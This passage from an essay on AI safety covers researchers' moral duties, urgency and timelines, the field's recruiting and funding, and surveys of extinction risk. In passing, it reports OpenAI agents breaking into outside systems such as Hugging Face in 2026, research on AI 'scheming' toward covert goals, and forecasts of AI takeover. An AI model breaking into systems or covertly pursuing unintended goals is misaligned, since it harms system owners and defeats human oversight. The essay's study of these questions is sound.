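Many people reach the same career without any of this. Todd gives the example of Neel Nanda, who expected to go into finance when he was a mathematics undergraduate and was sceptical of longtermism. After several internships in AI safety, Nanda decided that advanced AI was a real threat to people alive today and that he could do concrete work on it. He now leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal workings of AI models. 80,000 Hours says that AI would plausibly stay near the top of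 its list even if future generations didn't count, provided that AI as capable as people could arrive as soon as 2030. If it dropped that forecast and also gave no weight to future generations or animals, its top problem might be global health.

### Having built it, and knowing about it

People who helped to make a dangerous thing may owe something because of what they did, whether or not they are now the best people to deal with it. A retired engineer who invented a method that modern AI relies on might have little influence left, and so little duty under the argument from impact, but he could still feel obliged to speak. Wiener had this kind of duty in mind when he called the moral position of his field's founders "not very comfortable".

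It is less clear what makers owe. They might have a duty to stop contributing, warn people or try to repair the damage. These duties can conflict with the argument from impact, which may give a worried engineer reason to stay where she has influence even if she feels complicit and thinks she should leave. How much she owes also depends on what she could have foreseen. Someone who improved image recognition in 2012 had much less reason to expect superintelligence than someone who joined a frontier lab in 2026.

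Knowing about a danger that few others know about creates a different kind of obligation. A passer-by who is the only person to notice smoke should ring the fire brigade, even though she didn't start the fire and can't put it out. In AI, the people best placed to notice danger include staff who see models before release and evaluators who test them. An evaluator who had no part in building a model may know that it behaved badly in a test that nobody outside the company has heard about. Her duty is to tell people who can act on the information, and it weakens once they know.

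Geoffrey Irving seems to feel both the duty of people with rare knowledge and the duty of people who built the technology. He has worked for OpenAI and DeepMind and is now chief scientist of Resolution, an AI nonprofit. In a Reuters interview that appeared in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, he said, "It's on me and the rest of the field to be direct." He was taking part in a project that records current and former lab employees speaking to the public about the risk. His statement is about telling the truth, which fits the first duty, but because he has worked at these labs, it is hard to separate from the second.

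Inside knowledge has limits, though. An employee may have unique evidence of how a model behaved last month, but most of the arguments about whether a much more capable system would kill everyone are public. Her job therefore gives her much less authority on extinction than on the behavior she observed.

### Heroic responsibility

The most demanding account of duty comes from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel Yudkowsky published online between 2010 and 2015. When Harry and Hermione discuss the bullying of other pupils, she says that the responsible thing would have been to tell Professor McGonagall and let her deal with it. Harry disagrees and argues for what he calls heroic responsibility: "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". He says Hermione can't consider her job done once she has told a teacher, because if Hannah, another pupil, still gets beaten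 up, Hermione has failed.

LessWrong's *Heroic Responsibility* defines heroic responsibility as "the responsibility to get the job done no matter what", without shifting any of it on to others. In its Harry Potter example, telling Professor McGonagall about a problem may well be the right first step, but Hermione then has to find out whether it worked and try something else if it didn't. By this standard, an AI company employee who reports an alarming test to the safety committee has done what her contract requires, but she still has to consider what to do if the committee ignores her.

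This idea understandably appeals to people who fear AI. Passing a problem to the proper authority makes sense when the authority is competent, but many of these people doubt that anyone in charge can handle superintelligence. The idea also matches Yudkowsky's insistence, after he changed his mind about AI, that a new belief had to change what he did.

However, the idea is hard to defend as a way of assigning blame. Harry says that "even trying your best isn't an excuse", but nobody is at fault for failing to do the impossible. It works better as a habit of thought. Someone who treats an outcome as their own responsibility will look for options they would otherwise miss, and won't stop at the first respectable excuse. A nurse who suspects that a doctor has prescribed the wrong dose should ask again if the first answer makes no sense, but she shouldn't secretly change every prescription she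 dislikes, because the doctor may know something she doesn't. Likewise, people who are less willing to defer to a company or government they distrust have to be more careful about whether they are right.

### Why it has to be now

The hurry comes from short timelines rather than from these arguments. A person could feel bound to work on AI safety and still spend ten years preparing. But one year of work is a third of the time left if the outcome will be settled in three years, and a twenty-fourth if it will be settled in 24. A five-year doctorate would finish too late in the first case but might be excellent preparation in the second.

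Most people don't know which case they are in, and uncertainty adds to the urgency. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to three years and a 70% chance to 24. This year is a third of the time left in the first case and a twenty-fourth in the second, so on average it is 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.7 × 1/24, or about an eighth. Dividing one year by the average wait of nearly 18 years would give only about an eighteenth. The short timeline counts for more than its probability suggests because each year is a much larger part of it.

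The deadline may also come well before the disaster. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes the time until AI can do various things, the time until everyone is dead, and the time until the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions no longer change the result. Someone who wants to prevent a disaster has to act before that point, even if nothing visible goes wrong for years afterwards.

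By November 2026 some prominent people thought the point of no return could be very close. Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months and called for a pause. Mowshowitz himself thought it unlikely but realistic that humanity would pass the point of no return in 2027. He had seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it that year.

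A short deadline matters more because the mistake that people in AI safety fear most is one that nobody could undo. This is why 80,000 Hours says that "we can't just wait to see how things go", even though it admits that it doesn't know how AI will turn out.

The podcaster Liron Shapira debated this in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE* with Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur who worried about AI doom in 2016 but later changed his mind. Korman expected security failures to give people many chances to learn and to stop dangerous development if necessary. "Bad things can happen without it being extinction," he said. Shapira answered that he couldn't see anyone with a button that would stop all the AI companies. Korman suggested that one company would raise the alarm about another and that the president could send drones if it came to that.

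They disagree about whether serious but survivable failures will come first, and about whether anyone will respond in time. On Korman's view, there is still reason to work on safety, because someone has to notice the early failures and know what to do about them, but the next three years look less like the last chance.

### Small chances of enormous stakes

A common objection to this reasoning is that large enough stakes can justify anything. If 10²³ lives are at risk, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them is worth as much as saving 100 billion lives, and a person would have to give up everything else for a project that will almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed thief promises his victim an astronomical reward for handing over his wallet.

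The usual reply is that the risk from AI isn't tiny. 80,000 Hours points out that Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two of the best-known critics of the case for power-seeking AI, still put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%. Anyone who thought their plane had a 1% chance of crashing would want people to work on making it safer.

This answers only part of the complaint, because the chance that AI causes a catastrophe is different from the chance that a particular person prevents it. In the example above, if the field lowers the risk by one percentage point, a person's equal share is a probability of about 1 in 110,000. If the field lowers it by 0.01 of a point, the share is about 1 in 11 million. People routinely fasten seat belts against smaller chances on a single journey, without regarding this as a case of Pascal's mugging.

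The complaint succeeds against the strictest longtermist version of the argument. If the number of future lives is large enough, no probability is too small to create an obligation, and the answer depends on guesses that no evidence could check. 80,000 Hours concedes that it is unusually open to work that may have no effect, and that others prefer problems where they can be more confident of helping. The argument is much stronger when it is based on people alive today.

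### The problem of many hands

Thousands of engineers, managers, investors and officials have a part in building advanced AI, and so do millions of customers. If it ends in disaster, it may be hard to say who is responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible.

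An engineer at a frontier lab might excuse herself by saying that she wrote only a small part of the code, her manager chose the project and the board approved the release. Thompson proposed judging people in such cases individually, on causal and volitional grounds. Roughly, this means asking whether their actions contributed to the result and whether they acted knowingly and freely. He rejected putting all the responsibility on whoever is at the top or spreading it over the whole organisation, because he thought both distort the idea of responsibility.

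By this test, the engineer is partly responsible for a disaster if her work contributed to it, she understood the danger and she could have refused. She isn't responsible for everything the company does. Heroic responsibility goes too far, because under it each of several thousand people is at fault for the whole result. Thompson's approach fits the duty of makers better, although he wrote about decisions officials had already made, and the disaster that AI safety workers fear hasn't happened.

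In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) also gave a practical reason to care about who is responsible. He argued that when responsibility is hard to assign, failures are harder to investigate and correct. An organisation will find it hard to learn from a dangerous result if nobody is answerable for it. In AI, this supports making named people responsible for particular safety decisions before anything goes wrong, so that a worried employee knows whom to tell and who has to answer.

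### Overestimating one's own influence

The figure of 75,000 lives overstates the contribution of the person who calculates it. It is an average, and a few researchers or officials may account for most of whatever the field achieves. Someone who takes a job that an equally good candidate would have filled adds almost nothing by taking it. The calculation also divides all the credit among 1,100 people. If the funders, journalists and legislators who helped also claim credit for the same percentage point, the same lives will be counted several times.

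More fundamentally, *Against neglectedness* argues that the framework doesn't apply to problems where progress does comparatively little good until all the pieces are finished and put together. Alignment might be one of them. If a superintelligence is safe only when every part of the solution works, a field that completes 90% of the work may save nobody, and then no individual can claim credit for a share of lives saved.

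Todd answers that many small improvements can together reduce the risk, even if none solves the problem alone. A test might catch one failure and a monitoring system another. This is plausible for systems that people can still switch off and retrain, but much less certain for one that can outwit them. Todd admits that progress on AI risk is much harder to verify than progress on global health. A charity that distributes malaria nets can count the deaths it prevents, but an alignment researcher may work for a decade without learning whether she helped. Without that feedback, people can easily believe what they would like to about their own importance.

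The possible gain from this work is so large that a person can cut their estimate of it by a factor of a hundred and still have a good reason to try. The greater danger is that the work does more harm than good, since someone who exaggerates its benefits may tolerate more harm in pursuing them.

### Mistakes made in a hurry

People can use urgency to excuse bad decisions. Those who think they have two years left may skip outside review, ignore a colleague's doubts, or help build something dangerous because a less careful rival is close behind. They may also ruin their health or spend all their savings. Todd warns that someone who has burned out won't have much impact, however pressing the problem is.

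Mowshowitz is as alarmed as almost anyone, but in November 2026 he thought some people were overreacting to the latest forecasts. They had begun to expect superintelligence in 2027, which he considered only a real possibility. In his view, a plan is bad if it needs more time than people may have, or if it assumes that everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. A researcher who abandons her training for a project that matters only if the world changes in 2027 is making the second kind of bad plan.

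Defenders of urgency can fairly say that emergencies exist and that deciding slowly is also a decision, but an emergency is a reason to follow the checks that fit in the time available. Surgical teams still count their instruments in an urgent operation, because haste makes them more likely to leave one inside the patient. The best example of the danger of haste in AI is probably Yudkowsky's early rush towards the Singularity, which he later judged could have been fatal.

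## How does the community draw people in and keep the concern alive?

People who feel a duty to prevent an AI catastrophe usually got the idea from others who already held it, in a student group, an online course or a forum. Many later find their jobs, grants and friends in the same circle. The main sociological study of the field, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), describes that circle. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, wrote it with four colleagues from Princeton.

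### What Ahmed and her colleagues found

Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had known the community since she was a graduate student at Berkeley, where its members formed a tight cluster at the edge of AI events. When Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist, began giving away large sums through the FTX Future Fund in 2022, she wanted to see what such a close-knit group would do with the money. She and her colleagues began their study with the fund's grants, asking who did AI safety work and how outsiders joined. They then analysed four places where members recruit people and produce knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

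Some scholars argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one epistemic community, whose moral convictions and claims to knowledge support each other. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than any other disaster has a reason to study dangers for which there is little ordinary evidence. That person will rely on thought experiments and forecasts, and if these make the danger look likely, the moral case for studying it becomes stronger.

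Close description can show how a forum or a contest influences what members believe, but not how many of them believe it. Nor can it show whether the community reinforces those beliefs more strongly than climate science does, which also combines moral concern with forecasts.

Members post unreviewed work on the forums, and others quickly build on it. 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, turns readers into applicants. It runs a large job board and long told readers that AI safety was important, solvable and neglected. Ahmed told the hosts of the philosophy podcast *Overthink* (Episode 101) that the field is no longer neglected, because so much money now goes into it. 80,000 Hours could reply that a few thousand people are still very few for a problem that might kill everyone.

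Forecasting puts a date on a philosophical possibility. In 2024, Ahmed wondered what people who expected either disaster or utopia within three to five years would say when the time was up. The first of those deadlines falls in 2027. Podcast notes for *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* describe the community as "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency". Members do alarm one another, but they also have new evidence to be alarmed about, such as OpenAI agents breaking into outside systems in 2026, so repetition can't fully explain their urgency.

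Much of the research appears first, or only, on the forums. By 2022 a collection of alignment writing held 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, compared with 707 full-length papers from the main preprint server. Ahmed complains that the terms used in this work are so loose that nobody can point to a clear success. Todd partly agrees, admitting that progress on AI risk is hard to verify.

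*Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, September 2022) offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that would inform the fund's basic assumptions about AI. At the time, the fund estimated that if anyone built AGI by 2070, there was a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it and suffer an existential catastrophe. An entrant could win the top prize by persuading the fund to move that estimate below 3% or above 75%. Offering so much money for arguments against its own view suggests that the fund was open to criticism. But the contest required arguments about probabilities, so critics who think nobody can meaningfully estimate the chance of such a catastrophe had nothing to enter.

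Whether all this makes one coherent community is debatable, because members seem to share institutions and friends more reliably than a doctrine. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Community Exists but Its Impact Is Uncertain* compares it to a lump of play-doh that "takes the shape of whoever held it last". Ahmed found most of the people she interviewed "very earnest", but not all of them were effective altruists or longtermists. She kept meeting people wearing effective altruist T-shirts or similar items who said they liked the community but didn't accept all the ideas. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts and met more opposition to the standard views than he expected.

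### From reading group to job

Ahmed and her colleagues open their paper with an imagined computer science student. She joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, chooses her career accordingly and takes a job at a company that builds language models, where she spends her evenings reading about how to make those models safer. The recruits they noticed had mostly studied computing, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics or philosophy. Besides Bostrom, they had read William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, two books by Oxford philosophers about humanity's long-term prospects.

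The next step is often a course. BlueDot Impact runs online courses in which small groups discuss set readings with a facilitator. ARENA, a roughly month-long bootcamp in London, teaches programmers the machine learning skills needed for safety research. MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, then gives early-career researchers about three months with an experienced mentor, who may work at a frontier lab.

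According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and the program is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. When MATS surveyed its early alumni in 2024, about four fifths of those who answered said they were working on alignment. But MATS picks people who already want to do this work, so the survey doesn't show how many would have done it anyway. The survey also leaves out everyone MATS rejected. Some of them presumably believe that the next few years will decide whether humanity survives, and feel that their help isn't wanted.

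Recruiters reason that they multiply their impact by bringing in other people like themselves. *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game*, a LessWrong post, calls this the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument". The post accepts the argument up to a point, but notes that if everyone recruited, nobody would do the research. Organisers also find it much easier to count new members than to tell whether any of them reduced the risk.

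Another organiser worries about what recruits learn. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes reading-group members who skim the texts, or notice they are confused, and leave believing the conclusions anyway. People who never understood why AI might be dangerous will struggle to notice when the reasons change.

Selection also helps keep the concern alive. The people most worried about the danger are the most likely to apply for fellowships and to stay in the field, and after a few years they choose the next fellows. Agreement inside the field is therefore weak evidence that the danger is real. It isn't evidence against the danger either, since fields that study real dangers, such as seismology, also attract people who take those dangers seriously.

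AI safety work can eventually pay very well. Ahmed mentions salaries of perhaps $400,000 for alignment work at Anthropic, and Transformer puts the average computer science PhD stipend at roughly a fifth of OpenAI's median technical salary. At small organisations, it helps to know the person hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, said it was "just so much easier" to take on someone he knew, because he had to vet a stranger from the internet first. He is surely right, but a talented person in Lagos or Jakarta therefore starts well behind someone equally able who goes to parties in Berkeley.

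### Who pays

Government science agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research, so most nonprofits in the field depend on donors, usually ones close to effective altruism. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Transformer reports that the funder has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI", and that a small circle of like-minded donors supports much of the field's training, including MATS and ARENA. One sign that Coefficient Giving's grantees can criticise the circle they belong to is that Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, published these figures in an article attacking the field's insularity.

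For most of 2022, AI safety had a second big donor, the Future Fund. When it launched that February, it said it would give away at least $100 million within the year, and by September it had committed about $160 million. Some of this went to people with no particular loyalty to the cause. Ahmed describes professors who used a grant to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching and thought of it simply as money from somewhere. Separately, Bankman-Fried's companies invested $500 million in Anthropic, far more than the fund gave to safety research.

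In November 2022 FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead, who had led it, told entrants that the AI prizes would very likely never be paid. Some charities never received money they had counted on. Others had to worry about money they had already spent, because it came from a business that had defrauded its customers and the bankrupt company's lawyers wanted it back. Effective Ventures, then the legal home of 80,000 Hours, agreed to return almost $27 million.

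Ahmed had asked her co-authors in 2022 why the study would matter if the whole community dissolved within a year, but the community grew instead. ChatGPT appeared less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, and the subject suddenly interested far more people than Bankman-Fried's money had reached. The field had briefly had two very large donors, and after the collapse it relied mostly on one. Beckstead advised entrants to send their essays to a contest at Open Philanthropy. Quintin Pope, the critic of the takeover argument, was one of the winners, so the remaining donor was also willing to pay for disagreement.

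Donors also pay for journalism. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that philanthropic money places fellows in major newsrooms, and that around a fifth of the people on TIME's recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety. She worries that readers mistake a niche view for the consensus. The worry is reasonable, but confirming it would require comparing what the fellows write with what their colleagues write, and she doesn't offer that comparison.

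### A field outside the universities

For years, universities were partly responsible for the AI safety community's separation from academia. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". People who couldn't get computer science departments to take their concerns seriously built their own forums, nonprofits and fellowships.

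AI safety researchers now have practical reasons to stay outside academia. Academic labs can't afford to train frontier models, and a doctorate takes too long for people who expect transformative AI soon. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science is also slow and unpaid, and some reviewers have ChatGPT do it for them.

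This speed has drawbacks, however. To join the Alignment Forum, a writer needs the trust of existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough. When Krueger asked non-academic researchers in 2023 why they didn't publish in the usual places, one answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Many of these people also live together, date one another and move between the labs, the nonprofits that test the labs' models and the foundations that fund the nonprofits. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these ties honestly, but an evaluator can find it awkward to publish bad news about a friend's model.

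Researchers in an insular field can also misread their own results. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers badly wanted the animals to talk, and they read too much into the animals' behaviour. Summerfield's group thought that people who fear rogue AI might likewise over-interpret odd behaviour in a model, especially when a small set of overlapping authors writes most of the papers. The group wants stricter experiments because it takes the risk seriously.

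AI safety and ethics researchers mostly write papers with people in their own field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* measures co-authorship across twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and finds that 83.1% of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics. The figure is 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The links between the two fields depend on few people. About 5% of papers account for more than 85% of these links, and removing the 400 best-connected authors raises the overall share of collaborations within a single field to 90.7%.

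This is good evidence of a split, but it doesn't show that the split is unusual. Randomly reshuffling the network produces far less separation, which rules out chance, but the study doesn't compare safety and ethics with another pair of neighbouring fields, and researchers nearly everywhere write mostly with people who share their speciality. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used both safety and ethics vocabulary, which makes the separation look milder. The study also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where the people most worried about extinction do much of their writing, so it can't show how closed that group is.

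*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a 2026 sociology conference paper, maps collaborations on AI safety and finds that some researchers with mixed credentials connect universities and companies. The gap between universities and companies may be easier to close than the one between safety and ethics, since researchers in both places want to run experiments on the same models.

Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that safety research needs much stronger evidence than ordinary AI research, because it has to show what a system will not do even in the worst case, rather than what it can do on average. A model that behaves well 99.9% of the time may still be unacceptable if the remaining 0.1% includes a catastrophe. To fix the field's standards, he proposes a code of eight principles, with a scoring scheme that journals, funders and labs could apply. One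 principle is that someone independent should verify the central claim.

In a pilot, Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found no independent replication, audit or outside test of the main claim in any of them, though nine discussed their limitations properly. With so few papers, the true share with independent verification could be as high as 28%, and Navaie, who advocates the reform that the result supports, coded all ten himself. Even 28% would be low for a field that hopes to rule out disasters. Getting anyone to adopt the code is a harder problem, because a lab that submits to it alone will publish more slowly than its rivals. Navaie admits that this gives everyone a reason to wait for somebody else to go first.

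### Living with the forecast

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong. He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, so people should help it die with slightly more dignity. Some readers hoped the post was an April Fools' joke. He teased them about this at the end, but he had been saying much the same thing in earnest for months.

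Yudkowsky defined dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, not as calm acceptance. On this scale, doubling the odds earns the same amount of dignity however small they were, so moving them from one in a million to two in a million counts as much as from one in a hundred to two in a hundred. This gives people who expect to fail something they can still achieve. Yudkowsky also hoped it would protect them from false hope, because someone who must believe in success to keep going will be tempted to assume whatever makes success look possible, or to try something reckless and unethical as a last chance.

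Many readers hated Yudkowsky's proposal that people aim to "die with dignity." One commenter replied that this felt the same as giving up, whatever the odds, and that he would fight much harder for a wonderful future than for dignity. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI and security, suggested "playing to your outs" instead. A card player who is losing badly works out which cards could still save the game and plays as though one of them will come. All three wanted people to keep trying to raise the odds of survival, but they disagreed about which way of thinking would let a person do that for years without despairing or fooling themselves.

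The forecast has changed how some people live. In 2025 Soares, by then MIRI's president, told The Atlantic that he doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, gave the magazine a similar reason. The same year Forbes reported on students who had left Harvard and MIT over AI. One of them, Alice Blair, feared that she might not live to graduate and took a job at Hendrycks's organisation. Other people hesitate to have children because of the forecast.

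These are anecdotes about people whom journalists sought out because their choices were striking. There seems to be no good study of how many people in AI safety have changed their savings or family plans, or of how many burn out. Effective altruists have surveyed mental health in their own movement, but the respondents volunteered, and they work on causes ranging from malaria to farm animals. The closest measure of morale is a 2024 survey of more than a hundred alignment researchers by AE Studio, a software company that does alignment research. Few of them thought the field was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrived, but this is weak evidence of distress, because people can hold that view without being distressed by it.

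Members have written a lot of advice for one another, and most of it is sensible. In a 2023 post, Mowshowitz told worried readers to keep saving for retirement, to have children if they wanted them, and above all not to take on debts that would ruin them if the world carried on as normal. Saving makes sense even for a pessimist. Someone who sees a 50% chance that money will be useless in 20 years should still value a pension at about half what other people do, and so should save somewhat less rather than nothing.

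Soares argued in 2015 that people shouldn't base their mood on the state of the world, because feeling grim in proportion to the danger doesn't reduce it. Anna Salamon, who runs rationality workshops in Berkeley, noticed in 2022 that people who took AI risk to heart often treated it like a house fire and dropped their hobbies, their friendships and any learning that would take years to become useful. Giving these up is reasonable during a week-long emergency but a bad way to live for a decade.

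In late 2022, a LessWrong member called Valentine made a harsher criticism. He thought that some readers had become hooked on fear, and that working on AI risk gave them a respectable way to avoid dealing with distress that had other causes. He told them to step back and calm down before deciding what to do about AI. He had no data, and a critic could say the same of anyone who worries. But his suggestion is easy to try, and someone who is still afraid after a few quiet months has some evidence about where the fear comes from.

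People outside the community may be better placed to give that sort of help. A housemate who shares the belief, or a manager who needs the work done, can't easily tell someone that the danger may be exaggerated, though a therapist who has never heard of alignment might mistake a considered belief for a symptom. People also have more to lose by changing their minds when they depend on the same few hundred people for their salary, housing and friends.

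## How worried are researchers, as far as surveys can tell?

In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median answer was a 10% chance that AI leads to human extinction or something comparably bad. AI Impacts, a small research project led by Katja Grace, ran the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, announcing them in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Everyone who took part had published at a leading AI conference or journal. According to SMARTmania, a Czech technology site, 1,489 people answered the question about extinction, and their mean answer was 18%. But only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied to the survey.

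The median is the middle answer, and the mean is the average, which a minority of very high answers pulled up. The political writer Richard Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, some as much as 100%. Five researchers who answered 1%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 53% would also have a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. The median better describes the typical researcher, but the mean is a better guide for someone who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right, because an answer of 53% then deserves as much weight as an answer of 1%.

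About three quarters of the respondents put the risk at 1% or more, and 1% is a large chance of everyone dying. Hanania therefore goes a little too far in concluding that the field "can't agree on anything".

AI Impacts ran earlier rounds in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that in the first two, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Grace and her colleagues reported the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One question asked how likely it was that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The median answer was again 5%, and the mean was 16.2%.

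The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, while the mean rose by less than two points. People like to answer in round numbers, so a median that has stayed at 5% for years can jump to 10% when a modest share of researchers become slightly more worried. Different people also answered each time. Researchers probably became more concerned, but by less than the doubling suggests.

The 2024 answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. They can't show how researchers reacted when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026.

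### The people who didn't answer

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2024 didn't reply, and their views could change the result completely. Suppose that the tenth who answered average 18% and that the rest would have averaged 5%. The true mean is then:

0.1 × 18% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.3%

If the rest would have averaged 25%, the true mean is 24.3%. Nothing in the answers can settle which is closer.

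Critics suspect that researchers who don't answer these surveys are less worried than those who do. When Grace (2024) posted *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the 2023 round, one reader objected that many researchers aren't much concerned about AI risk and may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts had emailed 18,459 working addresses in that round and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

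Grace has some good answers to criticism of the survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she blames misunderstandings for its poor reputation among some readers, and admits that her terse write-up in 2022 may have contributed. About 95% of the people who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have quit when they reached a question about extinction. AI Impacts also offered participants $50, which gave people with no strong views a reason to take part. These facts count against the idea that only worried people finished the survey, but we can't learn much from them about the people who ignored the email invitation.

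A far more selective sample shows how large the effect can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk at Harvard where the organisers asked the audience nearly the same question beforehand. The mean answer was 50.5%, three times the researchers' figure from 2023. Selection is only part of the explanation, since most AI researchers weren't there, two years had passed, and the organisers had added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded" and asked people to choose from ranges. But people who attend a talk about extinction are not a random sample, and writing to every author at a set of conferences is a much better method.

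### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts gave different versions of the extinction question to different groups in 2023. One version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways that AI could destroy humanity and can't be more likely than all of them together. Presumably a named cause makes the disaster easier to imagine. Another version added a limit of 100 years, and its median was also 5%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

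Wording has an even bigger effect on timelines. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Both questions assumed that science would continue without serious disruption.

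The trend is easier to trust than either date, because AI Impacts kept the questions much the same from survey to survey. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast for all tasks moved only from 2061 to about 2060, but it then came forward 13 years in the year ChatGPT became famous. The forecast for all occupations also came forward that year, from 2164 to 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) counts framing effects, like the gap between these two forecasts, among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. It also warns that the surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve, which would make the dates too early.

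Differing definitions of AGI also make survey answers hard to interpret. A researcher who says AGI already exists and one who expects it in 2047 may disagree mainly about what the word means. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports, in Romanian, on an online poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews conducted in October 2026. About 22% said that AGI already exists, though Cybernews had defined it fairly modestly, as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Just over half thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

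The same poll found that 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while almost 64% thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. An online poll of a hundred people is weak evidence, but the much larger 2023 survey found the same mix of optimism and worry. In that survey, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, and almost half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Surveys that report only how many researchers are optimistic therefore leave out most of what they think about the danger.

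Researchers rarely bring up extinction themselves. For Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a team hand-coded thousands of answers that AI researchers had written in their own words, and found worries that were mostly more immediate and more social than extinction. This is compatible with AI Impacts' results, since a researcher who writes about misinformation unprompted may still say 5% when asked about extinction. But it does suggest that asking researchers for the probability of extinction is a poor way to learn how often they think about it.

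Survey results also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, questioned in three rounds in late 2025, judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business went on as usual. The study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Because a single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, the finding is less alarming than it seems next to AI Impacts' results.

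People often drop the careful wording when they repeat survey results. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that the median researcher sees something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". The survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, which some people would survive. Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" was for the next decade, but a summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

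### Safety specialists

People who work on AI safety give higher estimates of the risk than machine learning researchers in general. In 2021, Rob Bensinger, who then worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, he reported a median estimate of 20% for the chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and 30% for the chance that this would happen because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended.

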